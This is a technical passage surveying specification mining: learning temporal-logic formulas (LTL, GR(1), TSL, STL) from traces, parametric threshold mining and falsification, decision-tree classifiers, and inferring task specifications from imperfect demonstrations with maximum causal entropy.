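Most of these comparisons use synthetic traces generated from known formulas, and they mainly measure running time and formula size. A learner can find the smallest consistent formula without recovering the one that generated the traces. Raha and colleagues found that the usual method of drawing random traces and labeling them with the formula often produces samples that a much smaller formula can separate. They designed their own generator partly for this reason.

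### Mislabelled traces

Suppose that someone labels 100 runs of the file program and marks one run of ⟨open, read⟩ as correct by mistake. A learner that must be consistent with every label has to find a formula that allows this run. If another copy of the same trace has the label "negative", no such formula exists. A more tolerant learner measures the share of traces that a formula misclassifies, known as its *loss*:

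$$\ell(\varphi) = \frac{|\{u \in P : u \text{ violates } \varphi\}| + |\{v \in N : v \text{ satisfies } \varphi\}|}{|P| + |N|}.$$

If **F** close classifies the other 99 runs correctly, its loss is 1%, so a learner with a tolerance of 1% can return it despite the mistaken label.

Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, adapted the SAT encoding to this problem with a *MaxSAT* solver, which must satisfy all hard constraints and satisfies as many soft ones as possible. The constraints on the formula's structure stay hard, but the requirement that the formula classify each trace according to its label becomes soft. Each mislabelled trace then leaves one soft constraint unsatisfied instead of making the whole problem unsolvable.

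Scarlet needs only a small change, which is to accept any formula whose loss is within the tolerance. Raha and colleagues found it faster than the MaxSAT method on the same 256 samples, with tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%.

A tolerance for misclassified traces can also make the trivial formula *true*, which allows every trace, a possible result again. In a sample of 95 positive and 5 negative traces, *true* misclassifies only the 5 negative ones, for a loss of 5%. A learner with a tolerance of 5% may therefore return it even if every label is correct.

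### Positive traces only

With no negative traces, the smallest consistent formula is again *true*. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy et al., 2022) therefore applies the combined preference for small and tight rules to LTL. Its method looks for a formula that is as tight as possible among those of size at most $n$ that fit every positive trace.

Roy and colleagues use a search that generates its own negative examples. Given a current formula, a SAT solver looks for another formula within the size limit that fits all the positive traces but rejects some trace that the current formula allows. That trace becomes an artificial negative example, which steers the search towards tighter formulas. The search ends when no tighter formula exists within the limit.

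For the file log with zero, one and two reads, and a limit of $n = 2$, the formulas open and **F** close are both as tight as possible. Neither implies the other, so the method can return either one. With a limit of 4, it could combine them into open ∧ **F** close. An artificial negative example shows only that a tighter formula is available. Nobody has judged the trace to be wrong, and it may be a correct run missing from the log.

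### Formulas for building controllers

A verifier can use any mined formula, but some applications need a formula with a particular structure. *Reactive synthesis* automatically builds a controller that satisfies a specification whatever the environment does. A specification is *realizable* if such a controller exists. A formula that separates good traces from bad may be unrealizable because it requires the controller to do something that only the environment can do.

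*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hardware design. A miner that searched all of LTL returned **F** $x_{16}$, where $x_{16}$ is a signal that sender 16 uses to make a request. The formula separated the traces, but no controller can force a sender to make a request.

Their tool, GR1MINE, searches a fragment of LTL called GR(1), in which every formula has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system provides these guarantees". A simple case is

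$$\mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,J \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\mathbf{F}\,K.$$

On infinite traces, this means if $J$ happens infinitely often, so does $K$. For example, $J$ could be "the bus is free" and $K$ could be "the controller grants access". The full form allows several such conditions on each side, plus conditions on the start of the trace and conditions that must always hold. Synthesis from GR(1) takes time polynomial in the number of states of the system, while synthesis from general LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

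GR1MINE keeps the temporal operators fixed and uses Neider and Gavran's encoding only for the propositional parts, such as $J$ and $K$. The user assigns each proposition to the environment or the system. Conditions like $J$ may use only the environment's propositions, and conditions like $K$ may use only the system's, so a request signal can never appear in a guarantee. The tool starts with single propositions and gradually allows more conditions and more complex ones. Much of the encoding stays the same between attempts, so the solver can reuse results from failed attempts.

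Kouteili and colleagues compared GR1MINE with ATLAS, a miner that lets users restrict the structure of the formula. They used 60 GR(1) specifications and 60 other LTL specifications, and generated 20 positive and 20 negative traces from each. The time limit was three minutes per specification.

| | GR1MINE | ATLAS, all of LTL | ATLAS, restricted to GR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula found, GR(1) specifications | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
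| Formula found, other specifications | 38 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Unrealizable formulas | 0 of 98 | 12 of 51 | 0 of 23 |
| Total time, GR(1) specifications | 595 s | 6,561 s | 8,579 s |

Restricting ATLAS to GR(1) made its formulas realizable but slowed it down, because it still encoded the full meaning of LTL and treated the GR(1) form as an extra constraint. GR1MINE saves time by never searching over temporal operators. These figures show that GR1MINE's formulas separate the traces and that a controller can satisfy them, but not whether they are equivalent to the original specifications.

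### Traces that contain data

LTL propositions are either true or false, whereas many traces record numbers, such as a player's coordinates in a game. One workaround is to turn each binary digit of a number into a proposition. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) tried this on simple games and got formulas such as "the second binary digit of *x* is eventually 1". That formula separated winning traces from losing ones but had no useful meaning in the game.

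Their own method uses a finite-trace version of *Temporal Stream Logic* (TSL), which adds two kinds of basic statement to LTL. Predicates compare values, as in "*x* equals the goal's *x*". Updates describe how a value changes, as in $[x \leftarrow x + 1]$. The traces contain only the raw values, so the miner first has to discover the updates.

It does this with a *program synthesizer*, a tool that finds a function that matches given inputs and outputs. The miner starts with a separate function for every change in every variable, then merges changes that one function can explain. A change from 1 to 2 could come from many functions, but seeing changes from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 as well suggests $x + 1$. If several updates explain the same change, the miner chooses the one that fits most often across all traces. It can then treat every update and predicate as an ordinary proposition and pass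 the traces to an existing LTL miner.

The smallest separating formula is often too weak to build a controller from. In FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole, this formula was often just "eventually reach the goal". Kouteili and colleagues therefore mine two formulas, one of the form **F** ψ for the goal and one of the form **G** φ for what must always hold, and synthesize a controller that satisfies both.

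They illustrate the process with two winning and two losing traces. From these, the miner correctly infers the goal, but its **G** formula forbids the player to move up, which happens to separate the four traces. The resulting controller walks straight down into a hole. With this failure as a new negative trace, the miner instead finds a rule against entering two of the three holes. The next controller falls into the third hole, and after one more round the rule covers all three:

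$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(p = h_0 \vee p = h_1 \vee p = h_2).$$

Here $p$ is the player's position and $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the positions of the holes. The rule compares positions with each other and does not refer to particular squares, so it still applies when the holes move.

In the main experiments, the miner received at most 20 positive and 20 negative traces per game. With 12 of each from a single FrozenLake board, the resulting controller won all 50 test games on boards with the goal and holes in new positions. With 4 of each, it won 24. The researchers trained three imitation methods, including behaviour cloning with a neural network, on winning traces alone. Even with 1,000 traces from varied boards, none of them won more than 42 of the 50 games. These methods had the advantage of being given the available actions, but the miner had losing traces to learn from, and its controllers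 relied on a handwritten template that supplied the starting position and grid size.

The mined rules did not always work on new boards. In CliffWalking, the player has to walk around a cliff. In one experiment, every training trace came from a board with a cliff of height 1, and the miner found a rule that worked on that board but did not include the cliff's height. Even with the full 20 traces of each kind, the controller built from this rule won only 17 of 50 games on boards of other sizes. When the training traces came from varied boards, the controller won all 50. More traces from the original board could not have helped, because they would all have been consistent with the rule.

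Another limitation appeared in blackjack, where one strategy is to stop drawing cards once the hand is worth at least 17. The miner could not discover the number 17 from the traces because it only compares variables with each other. Kouteili and colleagues had to add such constants to the traces by hand, and they suggest that future versions borrow methods for inferring thresholds from data.

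## Finding time limits and thresholds in continuous signals

Rules for engines, vehicles and other physical systems contain many numbers like the 17 in the blackjack strategy. An engine may have to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), or a pressure may have to settle within two seconds of a disturbance. A trace of such a system is a *signal*, a record of one or more measured quantities over time. Engineers often know what kind of rule they want but not which thresholds and time limits it needs.

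### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced *signal temporal logic* (STL) in 2004. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a number, as in speed ≤ 90, and its temporal operators can have a time interval. **F**$_{[0,3]}$(speed ≥ 70) is true if the speed is at least 70 at some moment in the next three seconds, and **G**$_{[0,3]}$(speed ≥ 70) is true if it is at least 70 throughout those three seconds. Without an interval, an operator covers the rest of the trace.

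Here is the speed of a car, recorded once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 0 | 30 | 55 | 74 | 87 | 80 |

The trace satisfies **G**(speed ≤ 90), but only by 3 km/h. The *robustness* of a trace measures this margin. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it. (At exactly zero, the trace is on the border.) We can calculate it from the inside of the formula outwards:

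- speed ≤ $c$ has the score $c$ − speed, and speed ≥ $c$ has the score speed − $c$.
- ¬φ has the score of φ with the sign reversed.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ has the larger.
- **G** φ has the smallest score that φ reaches in the interval, and **F** φ has the largest.

For **G**(speed ≤ 90), the scores at the six readings are 90, 60, 35, 16, 3 and 10, so the robustness is 3. For **F**$_{[0,3]}$(speed ≥ 70), the scores at the first four readings are −70, −40, −15 and 4, so the robustness is 4. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives a robustness of 3. If the car had only two seconds to reach 70, the robustness of the second formula would be −15, because the car was still 15 km/h too slow.

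Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed scores of this kind for an older timed logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, did so for real-valued signals. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* that if a trace has a positive score, any trace close enough to it also satisfies the formula. For a trace with a robustness of 3, this includes any other trace that always stays less than 3 km/h away from it.

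### Templates with missing numbers

*Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced *parametric STL*, in which letters can replace the thresholds and time limits. A person supplies the form of the rule, as with Daikon's $x < y$, and the miner looks for numbers that make it true of the traces.

The template **G**(speed ≤ $c$) means "the speed never exceeds $c$". A trace satisfies it when $c$ is at least the trace's maximum speed, so three traces with maximum speeds of 87, 91 and 95 all satisfy it only if $c$ is at least 95. A limit of 500 would also fit, but 95 is the *tightest* bound because the third trace violates any lower limit. Asarin and colleagues consider it natural to look for the tightest rules when only positive traces are available, though a fourth trace could still reach 97 and violate the limit of 95.

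Templates with two unknowns usually have no single tightest answer. Consider **F**$_{[0,t]}$(speed ≥ $c$), "the speed reaches at least $c$ within $t$ seconds". The car in the table satisfies it for these values:

| Time limit $t$ (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible $c$ (km/h) | 30 | 55 | 74 | 87 | 87 |

"At least 55 within two seconds" and "at least 74 within three seconds" are both tight, and neither implies the other. The tight pairs form a trade-off curve, or *Pareto front*. The pair for five seconds is not on the curve because the car had already reached 87 after four seconds.

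The curve is easier to find if the template is *monotonic*, meaning that changing a parameter in one direction can only make the rule easier to satisfy. Here, a longer time limit or a lower speed makes the rule easier to satisfy. A trace that satisfies the rule for 55 km/h and two seconds also satisfies it for 40 km/h and three seconds, so the miner doesn't need to check the second pair.

Monotonicity also makes binary search possible. Suppose $t$ is 3 and $c$ is a whole number from 0 to 127. The miner tries 64, which works, so every lower number works too. It then tries 96, which fails, so every higher number fails. Trying 80, 72, 76, 74 and 75 in turn shows that 74 is the largest number that works. This takes seven checks instead of up to 128.

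Asarin and colleagues use a version of binary search for several parameters, which places each new check in the gap between the values known to work and those known to fail. They also tried computing the exact set of valid values with algebra. For a template with three parameters, the exact method took 84 seconds on a signal with 16 readings and hit the ten-minute time limit on one with 32. The search could handle all 1,024 readings of the original signal, although the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

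### Searching a model for counterexamples

Tight bounds depend heavily on which runs are in the log. If engineers can simulate a model of the system, they can look for more extreme runs. *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes a miner that does this for models of a controller together with the machine it controls.

Suppose the template is **G**(speed ≤ $c$) and the first simulated run peaks at 87. The miner proposes $c = 87$, the tightest value for that run. A second program, the *falsifier*, then searches for throttle and brake inputs that make the model break this rule. If it finds a run that peaks at 91, the miner adds that run to its traces and proposes $c = 91$. The loop ends when the falsifier can't find a counterexample.

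The falsifier uses robustness to guide its search. It describes each input signal by a few numbers, such as the size and timing of a push on the throttle, and starts from many random choices of these numbers. It then adjusts each choice to lower the robustness of the resulting run. If the robustness becomes negative, the falsifier has found a counterexample. A run that comes within 2 km/h of the limit is a better place to continue the search than one that stays 50 km/h below it, but a yes-or-no verdict would be the same for both.

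The falsifier serves the same purpose as L\*'s equivalence queries, but it may miss a counterexample. No algorithm can always find one when it exists for this general class of models. As in the applications of L\*, the resulting rule describes what the system does, so a counterexample is used to loosen the rule, not to report a bug.

If a template has several parameters, the user chooses which to tighten first and gives a range for each. For the trade-off curve above, suppose the ranges are 50 to 150 km/h and 0 to 5 seconds. Tightening the speed first gives 87 km/h within four seconds, while tightening the time first gives 55 km/h within two seconds.

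In one case study, Jin and colleagues supposed that an engineer wants a simulated car with a four-speed automatic transmission to stay below 120 mph and 4,500 rpm. Mining found that the car exceeds both limits, reaching maximums of 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm. These values are correct, which is easy to check because holding the throttle fully open produces them. The loop needed 120 simulations and less than two minutes when one number described the input, and 2,362 simulations and about 17 minutes with four numbers and more starting points.

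It had more trouble with the rule "after shifting into second gear, the car stays there for at least $t$ seconds". The mined value depended on how many starting points the falsifier used:

| Starting points | Simulations | Mined minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.14 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.06 s |

The gear signal takes only whole-number values, so small changes to the input usually leave the robustness unchanged and give the falsifier no guidance. With five starting points, the falsifier stopped early, and the miner returned a time that was too long by a factor of about 18.

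The most demanding test used an experimental controller for a diesel engine's air intake, in a model with more than 4,000 blocks. To find the highest peak in the air pressure, the miner tried seven bounds that the falsifier refuted before it found one that the falsifier could not refute. The search took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

The miner then searched for how long the pressure takes to settle near its target value. After four rounds, the mined settling time was almost as long as the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The falsifier had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers confirmed that this was a bug. A wrong value in a lookup table had caused it. The oscillation did not appear in about 100,000 simulations of a revised model.

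As in the Synoptic example, the mined result helped because people could see that it was unacceptable. Jin and colleagues point out that looking for the oscillation directly would have required a formula with a specific amplitude, frequency and starting time, none of which the settling-time template needed. They did not compare the loop with other ways of debugging the model, so it is unclear how much effort mining saved.

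### Positive traces without a model

For a self-driving car on real roads, engineers may have recordings of normal driving but no safe way to provoke failures. In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues describe a miner for this situation that takes positive traces and a template. Like the positive-only method for LTL in the previous section, it looks for tight rules. But here the template fixes the shape of the rule, so the miner uses tightness only to choose the numbers.

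Their example is the rule "within six seconds of starting a turn, the speed falls to $\alpha$ or below", for a trace in which the speed falls to 8. Choosing the $\alpha$ with the highest robustness leads to useless rules, because robustness increases with $\alpha$. It is 0 for $\alpha = 8$, 2 for $\alpha = 10$ and 992 for $\alpha = 1000$.

The opposite approach is to bring the robustness as close to zero as possible. However, a value of 7.99 is almost as close to zero as 8, and the trace violates the rule with 7.99. The absolute value of the robustness also has a sharp corner at zero, which causes problems for optimization methods that follow a slope. TeLEx replaces robustness with a smooth *tightness* score. For a simple comparison with robustness $r$, the score is

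$$\theta(r) = \frac{1}{r + e^{-\beta r}} - e^{-r},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting of at least 1. With $\beta = 10$ and a speed of 8, the comparison speed ≤ $\alpha$ has these scores:

| $\alpha$ | Robustness | Tightness score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | −0.5 | −1.64 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The score is negative if the trace breaks the rule. If the trace satisfies the rule, the score peaks just inside the border and then falls towards zero. A higher $\beta$ moves the peak closer to 8 but makes the calculation less stable. Because the score is smooth, TeLEx can use gradient-based methods, which Jha and colleagues found to be 30 to 100 times faster than gradient-free methods.

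TeLEx can't search for more extreme runs, so if the log contains no turns on a fast road, $\alpha$ will be too low for those turns.

### Learning the shape of the rule

All these methods need a template. In *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016) learn the shape of the rule as well as its time limits and thresholds, using traces labelled positive or negative. They start with a short list of simple templates, such as "$x$ exceeds $c$ at some point between $t_1$ and $t_2$", and combine them into a decision tree.

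At the top of the tree, the algorithm looks for the template and numbers that best separate positive from negative traces. Suppose there are six positive and four negative traces. Labelling them all "positive" gives an error rate of 40%. If five positive traces and no negative ones satisfy a condition, splitting on it and labelling each group by its majority mislabels only one trace, which lowers the error rate to 10%. The algorithm then repeats the search within each group until the groups are nearly pure or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

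Each path from the top of the tree to a "positive" group becomes a series of conditions joined by "and", and joining the paths with "or" gives one STL formula. For example, if traces that satisfy φ are positive, and those that violate φ are positive only if they satisfy ψ, the formula is φ ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ).

Negative traces also change which threshold is best. Suppose the positive traces peak at 87, 91 and 95 km/h and the negative ones at 120 and 130. Any limit from 95 to just below 120 separates them, but a miner with only positive traces would choose 95. Bombara and colleagues weight each trace by its robustness when they compare conditions, so the limit tends to lie well away from both groups. They expected the weighting to work better on new traces but left the comparison with unweighted trees for future work.

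They tested the method on two sets of simulated data. One contained 2,000 ship tracks, half from ships heading straight for a harbour and half from ships behaving suspiciously, for example by first turning towards an island. The formulas misclassified 0.4% of the tracks held back for testing, about a twentieth of the error rate of an earlier method. The other set contained 1,200 runs of an engine's fuel controller, half with sensor faults, and the error rate was 3.5%. A version with more complex templates did worse on both sets, at 0.7% and 5.4%, and took hours per training run instead of less than 20 minutes.

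People can read parts of the resulting formulas. In one ship formula, a condition meant that normal ships were in the harbour area for roughly the last 100 seconds. Another branch picked out normal ships that stopped before reaching the harbour, a pattern that is hard to see on a plot of the tracks. The full formula is much harder to understand because it combined five conditions, each with its own threshold and time limits.

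The tree-building method chooses one condition at a time, so it may miss a better combination. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (Liang, Cardona and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the whole tree as one optimization problem. Few methods can learn formulas with "until". Bartocci and colleagues found that this usually requires genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine candidate formulas.

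Recent work finds a formula's shape in other ways. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) learns from labelled traces, using a logic that adds whole-number time limits to LTL. It reduces the search for a timed formula to an easier search for an untimed one, the kind of problem that LTL learners solve. In *Video2STL* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, produces the specifications. Parametric mining then fits their numbers to recordings of expert movement, so that a robot can learn from the specifications.

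### Robustness compared with reward

Robustness and reward both score behaviour with a number. IRL infers the reward from demonstrations, whereas robustness is calculated from a stated rule, so an engineer can trace a score of −15 back to the reading and threshold that produced it. Unlike a reward function, robustness also has a boundary at zero between satisfying and violating the rule.

The two also treat time differently. A car that exceeds a limit of 90 by 5 km/h for one second has a robustness of −5, and so does a car that exceeds it by 5 km/h for an hour. A reward that charges for every second of speeding would give the second car a far worse total. (A later section compares what rewards and specifications can express.)

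Robustness can also be used to compute rewards. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), a user writes STL rules for a task and supplies demonstrations, some of which may be poor. The method scores each demonstration by its robustness and turns the scores into rewards for a robot. In one example, the robot must reach a target cell on a grid within nine steps and always stay at least one cell away from dangerous cells. One demonstration reaches the target but passes through a dangerous cell, so its distance from danger falls to 0 and its robustness for the safety rule is −1.

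An IRL method that assumed optimal behaviour would infer from this path that the demonstrator did not mind the danger. Puranic and colleagues instead give a negative reward to the dangerous cell and no reward to the rest of the path. A demonstration that satisfies every rule gets rewards that rise with each step. For example, a four-step demonstration with an overall score of 2 gets rewards of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

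Puranic and colleagues report better results than with maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard method. But their method also used the user's rules, which contain much of the information that IRL has to infer.

Anyone building a single reward from several rules must decide how to combine their scores. The scores may be in different units, so that a margin of 50 rpm counts for more than a margin of 3 mph. Jin and colleagues' software lets users weight the parts of a formula to correct for this. In later work, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, rescale all scores to the same range.

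Even when rule scores share a common scale, their sum can hide a poor result on one rule. Puranic and colleagues compare two runs scored (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) on three rules. Both runs total 4, but the researchers prefer the second because it satisfies all three rules with some margin. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the pairwise differences between a run's scores. These differences add up to 6 for the first run and 2 for the second, so a penalty of half that sum lowers the totals to 1 and 3.

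The 2021 method takes the relative importance of the rules from the user, while the 2023 method infers it from the demonstrations. Both take a weighted sum of the rules' robustness values, as many IRL methods do with features, but here each feature measures how well a whole trace satisfies a stated rule.

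## Inferring a task from an agent that may fail at it

Puranic and colleagues' method can learn from a demonstration that breaks a rule because a user has already written the rules. If nobody has, the learner must infer a rule from behaviour that may violate it. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) gives the example of an agent crossing a grid of coloured tiles in a wind that sometimes pushes it down. The agent heads for a yellow tile by a route that avoids the red ones, but the wind blows it off course and it never arrives. An observer can still guess from its moves that the task is to reach yellow and avoid red.

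### How a demonstration differs from a labelled trace

The LTL learners described earlier could not make this guess. Labeling the trace positive rules out "eventually yellow", which is part of the right answer. Labeling it negative is consistent with "eventually yellow", but also with every other formula the trace violates, such as "eventually visit the top left corner".

A demonstration has no label recording whether it satisfied the task, but it includes the agent's actions, and a model of the world gives the probable results of those actions and of the alternatives. For example, if the agent steers back towards yellow after a gust, that is evidence that it is trying to reach yellow, whether or not it gets there.

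Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, made this a formal problem by treating a specification φ as a yes-or-no reward on whole traces:

$$\varphi(\xi) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trace } \xi \text{ satisfies the specification} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Inferring the specification is then a form of IRL with a reward that can depend on history. The input is the same as in ordinary IRL, with demonstrations of a fixed length, plus a set of candidate specifications. The output is the most probable candidate given the demonstrations. The reward values 1 and 0 are a convention, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia found that almost any other pair would lead to the same result in their version of the method.

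### Maximum entropy

Calculating the probability of a candidate specification requires a model of how the agent behaves. Assuming that the agent is optimal is a poor choice. In a deterministic environment, an optimal agent never fails at a task it can complete, so a single failed demonstration would rule out the true specification.

*Maximum entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes by the agent. The method selects the probability distribution over traces with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, among those that reproduce certain averages from the demonstrations, such as the average distance to an obstacle. This choice adds as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond those averages.

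If every action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trace is then proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its total reward. A trace with a total reward of 3 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as a trace with a total reward of 1. The agent can make mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. (A later section considers what happens when such a model is wrong.)

For a specification, the only average to reproduce is $p$, the probability that the demonstrator satisfies it. Let $r(\xi)$ be the probability that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random produces the trace ξ, and let $q$ be the probability that such an agent satisfies φ. The maximum entropy distribution has the form

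$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi) = r(\xi)\,\frac{e^{\lambda \varphi(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where λ makes the success rate equal to $p$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Because φ(ξ) is always 0 or 1, the fraction has only two possible values, one for all the traces that satisfy φ and one for all the rest. Under random actions, the satisfying traces have a total probability of $q$. Their total has to become $p$, so the first value must be $p/q$. The total for the other traces has to change from $1-q$ to $1-p$, which gives the second value:

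$$\Pr(\xi \mid \varphi) = r(\xi) \cdot \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The factor $r(\xi)$ is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when we compare them. For the candidate "anything goes", both $p$ and $q$ are 1, and each demonstration has probability $r(\xi)$.

Suppose random actions satisfy a rule one time in ten, and we have five demonstrations. The method estimates $p$ as the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule. If all five do, then $p = 1$, and each demonstration is $1/0.1 = 10$ times as likely under this rule as under one that allows any behavior. The five together are $10^5$ times as likely.

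| Demonstrations that satisfy the rule | Calculation | Likelihood ratio against "anything goes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | $10^5$ | 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | $8^4 \times (0.2/0.9)$ | 910 |
| 3 of 5 | $6^3 \times (0.4/0.9)^2$ | 43 |
| 1 of 5 | $2 \times (0.8/0.9)^4$ | 1.2 |

One failure lowers the ratio by a factor of about 110, but it still strongly favors the rule. A learner that had to be consistent with every demonstration would have discarded the rule.

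For $n$ demonstrations, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$n\left[\,p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the demonstrator's success rate and the random one. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they differ more in either direction, so a rule that the demonstrator breaks unusually often would also get a high score. If no demonstration touches lava, "touch lava" scores the same as "never touch lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove this symmetry by assuming that the demonstrator is at least as good as random, which excludes any rule with $p$ below $q$.

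This likelihood allows for failures but does not account for how they happened. A failed demonstration multiplies the likelihood by $(1-p)/(1-q)$, which is less than 1 for any rule that the agent satisfies more often than chance. The windblown agent's trace would therefore lower the likelihood of the task it was attempting.

### Why the narrowest rule wins

Suppose all five demonstrations reach yellow and avoid red. Random actions satisfy "reach yellow" one time in ten and "reach yellow and avoid red" one time in fifty. The likelihood ratio is therefore $10^5$, or 100,000, for the first rule and $50^5$, or about 310 million, for the second. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proved more generally that if several rules allow the same demonstrations and each rule implies the next, the narrowest has the highest score.

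That is the right result if the agent was avoiding red. But the narrowest rule allows only the five demonstrated traces. If random actions produce one of those traces once in 200,000 attempts, its ratio is $200{,}000^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$. This rule overfits in the same way as the narrowest rule in the file example, which allowed only the three logged traces.

Unlike the measure of tightness in the positive-only LTL method, the probability $q$ can rank any two rules, even if neither implies the other. But it does not prevent overfitting, so either the hypothesis class must exclude rules that merely list the demonstrations, or the prior must give such rules low probability. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors essential for this reason, but leave open how to set them.

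Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues relied on the hypothesis class in their experiment. A robot on a grid had already been given the rules that it must reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava tiles. It had not been given the rule that it must not recharge while wet, which meant that after stepping on a blue water tile, it had to visit a brown drying tile before a yellow one. An operator gave five demonstrations to convey this rule. The candidates came from a small grammar over the four colours, which produced 930 rules after trivially false ones were removed. One of the wrong candidates was that the robot should be wet before entering lava.

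Counting the demonstrations that satisfy a candidate is easy, but calculating $q$ is much harder because it depends on every trace that random actions could produce. The researchers used the theorem to avoid most of these calculations. They first used a SAT solver to find which candidates imply which others, then searched from the strictest candidates to the loosest. The search skipped any candidate that allowed no more demonstrations than a stricter one directly before it, because such a candidate could not be the best.

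The search calculated $q$ for 172 of the 930 candidates and took about 95 seconds. It returned

$$\mathbf{H}\big((\text{yellow} \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\text{blue}) \rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{brown})\big).$$

The formula's temporal operators are past-tense versions of those in LTL. **H** means "at every step so far", **P** means "at some step so far" and **S** means "since". The formula requires that whenever the robot is on yellow and has ever been on blue, it has not been on blue since its last visit to brown. This is the rule the robot's operator had in mind. The robot could combine it with the rule it already knew using "and" (a later section compares this with adding rewards). However, the experiment involved only one task, and the search could find the correct rule only if the grammar contained it.

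### Separating choice from luck

Plain maximum entropy has a flaw in worlds with chance events. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between a detour that always leads to the goal and a shortcut along a ledge that leads there half the time and ends in a fall the other half. The agent is known to reach the goal 90% of the time. The table gives the probability of each trace for an agent that acts at random and for two models of the 90% agent.

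| Trace | Random actions | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, reaches the goal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Ledge, reaches the goal | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ledge, falls | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Maximum entropy multiplies the probability of each of the two successful traces by $0.9/0.75 = 1.2$ and reduces the probability of the fall. In the resulting distribution, the agent takes the ledge 40% of the time and falls on a quarter of those attempts, although the ledge makes it fall half the time. The model is wrong because it lets the agent choose whether it falls, which is actually a matter of chance. An agent that really reaches the goal 90% of the time can take the ledge only 20% of the time.

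Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that plain maximum entropy lets the predicted actions depend on future events, which makes the agent too optimistic. They consider the method suitable only if each action has only one possible outcome or the agent fixes all its actions in advance. In the wind example, the method would not predict that the agent corrects its course after a gust.

*Maximum causal entropy*, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, maximises only the entropy of the agent's actions, and each action may depend only on what has happened so far. Let $h$ be the history up to some point. The agent chooses action $a$ with probability

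$$\pi(a \mid h) = e^{\,Q(h,a) - V(h)},$$

where

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(h') \mid h, a\big], \qquad V(h) = \ln \sum_{a} e^{\,Q(h,a)}.$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the action and its outcome. The calculation works backwards from the end of the trace, where $V$ is θ if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. It averages over chance events using their true probabilities, so the model doesn't treat lucky outcomes as more likely than they are.

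The number θ is the *rationality coefficient*. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as θ rises its behaviour approaches the optimum. Since the success rate rises with θ, a binary search can find the θ that gives the required rate. In the ledge example, θ is 2.77. The detour is then worth 2.77 and the ledge half as much, 1.39. Because $e^{2.77}$ is about 16 and $e^{1.39}$ is about 4, the agent takes the detour with probability 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8.

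For an ordinary Markovian reward, the equations are almost the same, except that the current state replaces the history and each step's reward is added to $Q$.

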